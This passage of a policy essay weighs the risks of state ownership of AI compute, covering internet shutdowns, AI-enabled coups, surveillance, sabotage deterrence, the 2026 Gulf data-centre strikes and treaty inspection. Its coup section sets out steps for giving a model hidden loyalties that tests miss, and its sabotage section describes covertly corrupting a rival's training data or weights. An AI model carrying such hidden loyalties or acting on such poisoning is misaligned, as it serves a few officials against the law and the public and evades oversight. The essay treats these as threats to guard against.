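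Ownership may matter more for how thoroughly a state can control the network. Iran's state infrastructure company runs the country's main links to the outside world. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (2026) reports that the company silently discarded traffic during two national shutdowns in 2026, the second of which lasted 86 days. Iranian networks still appeared in the internet's routing system, so monitors that relied on routing data missed both shutdowns. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (2026) describes how the authorities restored services selectively after the January shutdown, using approved lists.

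### Ruling without people's cooperation

Rulers normally need many people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Their coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament.

Davidson, Hadshar and Finnveden argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check. They worry that leaders could make AI systems loyal to themselves instead of the law, that someone could build hidden loyalties into a model, and that a small group could keep the most powerful AI abilities to itself. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), a discussion of the paper, Davidson distinguishes military coups from executive coups, in which leaders already in office remove the limits on their power. The leaders of a government that owned most of the compute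 would be well placed to carry out an executive coup, since they would already have lawful control of the machines.

1. The government gets most of the advanced chips and a copy of the best model's weights, perhaps for good reasons such as security.
2. A few officials have the model trained to follow their orders even when those orders are illegal, or give it a loyalty that ordinary tests don't reveal.
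3. Ministries, intelligence agencies and the armed forces use the model for more and more of their work. Each person it replaces is one fewer who could refuse an order, leak it or go on strike.
4. The officials keep comparable AI away from courts, legislators, journalists and the opposition, who might have used it to discover the plan.
5. They cancel an election or ignore a court ruling. Civil servants walk out, but the government keeps working.

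Compute matters because it limits how many AI workers each side can run. Suppose a country's chips can run 10 million copies of a model that does the work of an official or analyst. A government with 90% of the chips could run 9 million copies, leaving 1 million for everyone else. If no owner had more than 20%, the largest could run at most 2 million, and the others could run at least 8 million between them. Five competing American companies own most of the world's AI compute, and nationalising them all would put their chips under one owner.

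The third step is the hardest. AI can do a lot of office work, but governments still depend on people for most policing and fighting, and a ruler can't replace an army in secret. The second step also needs skilled engineers, any of whom could expose it. The model might refuse to help if its developers had trained it well.

In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar considers the objection that almost everyone has a reason to stop power from becoming very concentrated, because almost everyone loses when it does. This is a good reason to expect resistance to an obvious coup. But people have to notice the danger in time and act together, and replacing tax inspectors or border guards with AI may look like an ordinary way to save money. Hadshar thinks gradual changes, such as inequality growing and the public understanding events less well, could be as dangerous as a deliberate seizure of power.

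### Favouritism and surveillance

A government could misuse public compute without planning a coup. If researchers and companies ask for 14,000 chips and the state has 10,000, officials have to turn some applicants away. They could put a hostile newspaper or a critical university at the back of the queue and blame the shortage. This would be harder to detect than a phone shutdown, which people notice within minutes, because a research group that doesn't get its chips may never find out why.

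Governments have already used research money to put pressure on universities. In April 2025 the Trump administration froze $2.2 billion in grants to Harvard after the university rejected its demands over hiring, admissions and campus politics. A federal judge ruled in September that the freeze was unlawful retaliation, and the government appealed. If Harvard's scientists had also relied on a federal AI cloud, the administration would have had another way to pressure them.

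A government could also reward loyal companies with early access to new chips or low prices. The R Street Institute cites warnings from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that politicians can use state companies for patronage and political finance. It also notes that the Trump administration used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Workers there may well have welcomed this, but a government could use the same power to keep an unprofitable data centre open in a marginal constituency.

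Another of R Street's examples weakens its case. The chairman of the US telecom regulator, Brendan Carr, has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and comments by late-night hosts. The government doesn't own those broadcasters, so selling its shares in other companies wouldn't protect them.

Networks also let their owners see who communicates with whom and, if the traffic isn't encrypted, what they say. *Quantifying Nations Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (2021) studied 75 countries and found that in 26 of them, at least one of the five most influential networks was state-owned. Ownership gives governments an opportunity to watch or alter traffic, but it doesn't prove that they do. A state-owned AI cloud could reveal more, since people ask AI systems about their health, legal problems and politics.

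### Private power and the right to refuse

Leaving infrastructure in private hands also concentrates power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' API use of language models in 2025, according to a figure cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Voters can remove a government but have no vote on who runs these companies. An executive could build a hidden loyalty into a model more easily than a minister could, because the executive's own staff train it. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues worry about company leaders as well as heads of state.

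Companies can also use their money to weaken the rules that would restrain them. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, cites a finding that one in four US federal lobbyists now works on AI. Someone who fears private power more than state power might reasonably see public ownership as a safeguard.

Private owners don't reliably protect people from the state either. In December 2010, Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks a day after a Senate committee's staff asked about it, though the company said it was only enforcing its terms. Brazil got internet providers to block X in 2024 (Schneier on Security, *Deliberate Internet Shutdowns*, 2025). After the September 11 attacks, the American telephone company Qwest refused to give the National Security Agency customers' call records without a court order, but AT&T helped the agency for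 years. By 2013, a secret court order required Verizon to hand over call records daily.

State ownership removes a company that could refuse the government's demands, though it adds less to the state's power than critics often suggest. A private company can demand a written order, challenge it in court, publish the number of requests it gets, or delay complying. Vodafone has published such figures since 2014. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic publicly objected to uses of its model that a state laboratory might have accepted without the public knowing. When the state runs the network, an official may only need to make a phone call. Governments already prefer to leave few traces, and they publicly acknowledged only a third of the protest-related shutdowns in 2025.

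This loss matters more for compute than for telecoms. Someone has to decide every day who gets chips, and if the state owns them, the government makes those decisions without needing a special order. A critic whom Amazon turns away can try Google, but would have no alternative to a state monopoly. A small public cloud that competes with private ones poses much less of this risk.

Public ownership can also give users new rights. The First Amendment bars the US government from punishing people for their opinions, but it doesn't stop Amazon from dropping a customer over theirs. In many countries, freedom-of-information laws cover public bodies but not companies. These protections help only if citizens can find out what happened and get a court to act.

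### Safeguards and their record

An independent operator could run the data centres under a board whose members serve long, staggered terms and can lose their jobs only for misconduct. Many central banks work this way, and rich countries with more independent central banks have tended to have lower inflation. But these protections work only as long as politicians respect them. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors of Turkey's central bank between 2019 and 2021, and inflation passed 80% in 2022.

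The operator would also need its own income, since a government can punish it by cutting its budget. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already approved for public broadcasting, and the corporation that distributed the money later closed. Fees from users would give a public cloud some protection, provided the government wasn't its largest customer.

Published rules should state how much capacity goes to each purpose and who chooses the users. The US Department of Energy gives up to 60% of the time on its leading open-science supercomputers to projects chosen through a yearly competition with outside reviewers, and keeps a smaller share for its own priorities. This seems to work well for science, but politicians have little reason to care which scientists get computing time. They would care much more about who used a cloud that served newspapers and opposition parties.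 The freeze on Harvard's grants went ahead even though expert reviewers had approved many of them.

Dividing compute among several sites under different authorities would make a takeover harder. A ministry might run one, a group of universities another, and regional governments a third, each with its own budget and staff and no way to switch off the others. Germany organised public broadcasting similarly after the Second World War by giving it to the states. When Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's government tried to start a national television channel under federal control, the Constitutional Court stopped it in 1961. In 2014 the court also limited politicians and others close to the state to a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national broadcaster. In Poland, where protection was weaker, a new governing party took only a few days at the end of 2015 to pass a law letting the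 treasury minister appoint the heads of public television and radio. One drawback of dividing compute is that if every site held a copy of the model weights, thieves would have three targets.

Legislative approval is most useful for exceptions to the rules. Britain's Treasury can override the Bank of England's decisions on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but its order lapses after 28 days unless Parliament approves it. No government has used the power since it became law in 1998. A similar law could let ministers take over a public cloud's chips during a cyberattack, but require them to inform legislators and get their approval to continue. For secret military work, a committee with security clearance could vote in private, though this would be a weaker check.

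Auditors could look for political bias in the records of who got chips. Suppose the operator refuses 30% of all applicants, and 50 applicants have publicly criticised the government. If politics played no part and the critics' applications were as good as the others, the operator would refuse about 15 of the critics. An auditor who found 30 refusals among them would have good reason to investigate. Auditors should also test the government's own models for hidden loyalties, although no current method can reliably rule them out.

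Courts can help people who lose access only if they act quickly. In 2025 a West African regional court ruled that Senegal's internet shutdowns had been unlawful, almost two years after they happened. The ruling may discourage future shutdowns, but it came too late for people who needed the internet during the protests. A law creating a public cloud could let users who lose access go to a judge within days and keep their service until the judge decides.

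## How would rival states respond?

A government might take over its country's AI data centres only to protect them, but a rival could easily and wrongly think it was preparing for military dominance. The rival might then build up its own AI programme, spy on the nationalised one or, in the worst case, attack it. The likely purpose of the data centres probably matters more to a rival than who owns them. The data centres that Iran attacked in the Gulf in 2026 belonged to Amazon, not to a government.

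### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe. The other state responds in kind, and both end up worse off even if neither wanted a conflict.

If the US government took over the largest American data centres after a theft of model weights, it would guard the sites, keep the research secret and reserve chips for national security. It would do the same if it were secretly building a decisive weapon, so Chinese officials would have to allow for that possibility. American officials could similarly mistake the Chinese state telecom carriers' investment in DeepSeek for the start of a state AI project.

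Some advisers want the United States to pursue AI dominance openly. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI first. If the government announced a takeover of computing and telecom infrastructure in those terms, it would find it hard to present the move as defensive.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind such a project, if true, make it self-defeating. The paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

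1. The first state to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage. This requires a very sudden leap in military power, since rivals could otherwise keep up, and a way to overcome nuclear deterrence.
2. States are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do.
3. A nuclear-armed rival would therefore see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories to stop it.
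4. Losing control of an AI that can defeat any army would be catastrophic. The sudden progress assumed in the first premise also leaves developers little time to learn how to control it.
5. If they do keep control, the few people in charge of the AI gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country.
6. Racing is so dangerous that each state would rather hold back, as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

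Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the attack in the third step might be avoided. The rival might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its project, but large data centres and their power use are hard to conceal. Or the rival might expect to win, but it would expect this only if the race were close, which would leave the United States no time to spare for safety.

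Better security wouldn't solve the problem either, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing the research has a stronger reason to attack. Very tight security would probably also concentrate the work at fewer sites, which are easier to destroy. This is a good argument against putting a nationalised AI project in one place, though Katzke and Futerman don't discuss ownership.

The last step relies on game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents a "trust dilemma", in which a state wants to race only if the other does. Their published payoff table seems to have two entries swapped, because as printed each state does better by holding back whatever the other does. This version fits their description, with the US payoff first in each pair.

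| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If *p* is the probability that China holds back, the United States can expect 10*p* from holding back and 1 + *p* from racing. It should hold back if *p* is above 1/9 (about 11%), so even unreliable inspections might give it enough confidence. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, *p* would have to be above 50%. If racing alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma.

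The argument therefore depends on how leaders see the payoffs. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build one. A treaty would have to reduce the chance of China building one to below 10% to change that decision, and a government that was overconfident about control would be even harder to persuade.

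The first premise is also doubtful. AI might increase military power gradually, as armies and companies learn to use it. Katzke and Futerman accept that other states could then keep up. That would make war less likely, but it would also give states less reason to nationalise data centres to win a race.

### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, also think a state project would alarm rivals, but they rely more on threats than on trust to prevent one. They expect that if any state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and that this threat would deter every state from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

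The sabotage could escalate in stages. Spies would first target developers' messages and devices. Hackers or insiders could then secretly corrupt the training data or weights so that the finished model performed poorly. A developer might not notice this early sabotage, because training runs are unpredictable even without interference. Rival states would next launch open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems, then missile strikes on data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

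Hendrycks and colleagues reject a plan close to nationalisation, in which the US government would use the Defense Production Act to send chips to a compound in the desert. Satellites could easily find the compound, and missiles could destroy it. Building it underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers or insiders could still compromise it.

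*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that sabotage could escalate into war. If developers learned to keep out hackers and insiders, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff is stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it. Precedents for such sabotage include cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War, but these are weak evidence about two nuclear powers at peace. In a closer case, which Hendrycks and colleagues mention, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

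It is also unclear when a state should carry out its threat. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a training run has no obvious point at which it becomes a bid for dominance. Destroying a data centre may not stop the project for long if the developer has copies of the weights elsewhere.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that mutual sabotage already described the situation between the AI superpowers. American companies have since built much larger data centres, and no Chinese attack to stop them is publicly known. China may not see commercial data centres as a bid for dominance, in which case a government takeover could make an attack more likely.

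### Is there really a race?

China's government may not be trying to build superintelligence first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the country's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The article also found no concerted government attempt to centralise compute, which a large state AGI project would need.

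American companies can gain from exaggerating the race. According to Transformer, Altman warned intelligence officials in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China researcher Kyle Chan calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". David Edelman, a former White House official, agrees that the idea of a race is too simple, but thinks it is rooted more deeply in China's politics and economics than in America's.

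Published plans are weak evidence of what a government might do in secret, and the Chinese government could change its mind. But if the United States nationalised its data centres to win a race, it would give China a stronger reason to start the project Washington feared. Beliefs about who is ahead could be dangerous even if wrong. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might take action against Taiwan, which makes their chips. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that a race would make war over Taiwan more likely.

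### When is a data centre a lawful target?

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an object such as a data centre qualifies only if its use or purpose makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The attacker must also take precautions to protect civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to them would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

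A state-owned data centre that only stores school records would fail the first part of the test. A private one that helps an army choose its targets would probably pass the first part, but might fail the second if the army could switch to another site within minutes. If the site also ran a hospital's computers, the attacker would have to consider the likely harm to patients. Just Security explains that these rules apply equally to both sides, whoever started the war.

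State ownership could still increase the risk of attack in practice. An enemy with poor intelligence might assume that a government site did military work, and ministries might find it convenient to put military and civilian work in the same building. But a government could also use its own sites to separate military computing from civilian computing, which would make commercial data centres safer.

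### The attacks in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Another drone landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, as Kelvin Chan (2026) reported in *Iran’s revenge*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut off power. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

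Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of Amazon's three "availability zones" in the United Arab Emirates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon keeps these groups of data centres physically separate so that one can fail without the others. Banks were among the customers that lost service. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a very large cloud provider.

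Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said that the sites supported "the enemy's military and intelligence activities" (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026, *In the Line of Fire*). Amazon has contracts with the US and Israeli militaries, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, but The Intercept (2026) found it unclear whether these sites did any military work. Vincent Boulanin, an arms-control researcher, told Euronews (2026) that they were very likely civilian and that the attack was therefore unlawful. He seems to be right on the public evidence, since a military contract with Amazon doesn't show what a particular building was used for.

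The disruption was fairly limited at first, but the damage lasted. Iran hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in March and April, according to the digital rights group SMEX. In July the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed the company's main site there with cruise missiles, but CNBC couldn't verify this (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*).

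On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data that customers had kept only in one of the Emirati zones (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). It also could not recover data kept only in Bahrain, where the damage affected several zones and exceeded what Amazon had designed its services to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

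US and Israeli forces also reportedly hit at least two data centres in Tehran, including one said to be linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Private ownership didn't protect Amazon, but these cases are too few to show whether state-owned sites attract more attacks. They are better evidence of the risk of keeping all of a country's data at home. Days before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine's parliament changed the law to let the government move data to foreign clouds.

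The attacks may also slow the Gulf's AI projects. By mid-September OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease at the planned 5-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi, according to a Wall Street Journal article carried by MSN, *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). The article doesn't show that the attacks caused the delay.

### Allies and customers

Friendly governments might also distrust a takeover. Many already worry about relying on American technology. At the Munich Security Conference, Edelman mainly heard Europeans worry that the United States might cut off AI services their companies depended on. The Biden administration planned to divide countries into three tiers, with different limits on the advanced chips they could buy. The Trump administration dropped the plan in May 2025, but a later government could bring it back. The November 2026 proposal to stop American companies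 from building data centres abroad is unlikely to reassure buyers. Intel has warned that even a minority government stake could hurt its foreign sales.

Private companies can offer foreign customers some protection. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its European cloud services. An American state-owned cloud couldn't credibly make that promise, because its owner might be the government giving the order.

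Foreign governments would probably respond by building more computing infrastructure under their own control. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) predicts that Europe will remain dependent on foreign chips anyway, and suggests that governments demand open software and systems that make it easier to change supplier. Governments could also run Chinese models with downloadable weights on their own machines, where no foreign company could switch them off. According to Edelman, some American companies are uncomfortable with Chinese models but use them because they can cost only 5% as much. An American takeover intended to beat China could therefore push some customers towards Chinese AI.

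### Would state-owned compute be easier to control by treaty?

State ownership could make a treaty easier to carry out. A government knows what it owns, so it could declare its chips and let inspectors in without overcoming a company's objections about trade secrets. It could also apply an agreed limit directly. But ownership isn't essential, since inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

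Letting inspectors see enough to detect cheating without learning military secrets is a harder problem. Katzke and Futerman draw on research suggesting that arms control works best when military uses of a technology are easy to tell from civilian ones, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the army and the economy. AI in general meets neither condition, but they think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on its results.

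One proposal is to keep training clusters away from computers that run military AI. A cloud that trained frontier models in the same buildings as the army's systems would be very difficult to inspect, whether or not the state owned it.

Inspectors would first need a reliable count of the chips, which they could check against manufacturers' sales records. They would also have to look for undeclared sites, using satellite images, electricity data and whistleblowers. A site with 100,000 chips of the kind Syed and colleagues modelled would need about 130 megawatts for its servers, which is hard to hide. But the same chips could be split among 100 sites, each with 1,000 chips and needing only 1.3 megawatts. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers could train a model across many sites or with much less compute.

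Inspectors would then have to check what the declared chips were doing, because the same chips can train a new model or serve customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine the code on site and report only whether it complied with the treaty. They admit this is speculative, and both governments would have to trust the AI that did the checking. They also propose joint off-switches that would let states shut down a dangerous project.

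Katzke and Futerman think the fear of restarting the race might be enough to enforce a treaty, while Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to break any treaty not backed by the threat of force. The 11% threshold in the trust game seems too low for a real government that believes its survival is at stake. A more realistic start would be to count chips and inspect the largest sites, whether public or private. State ownership would help only if the government opened its sites to inspectors, and a government that nationalised data centres to keep their work secret would have a strong reason to refuse.
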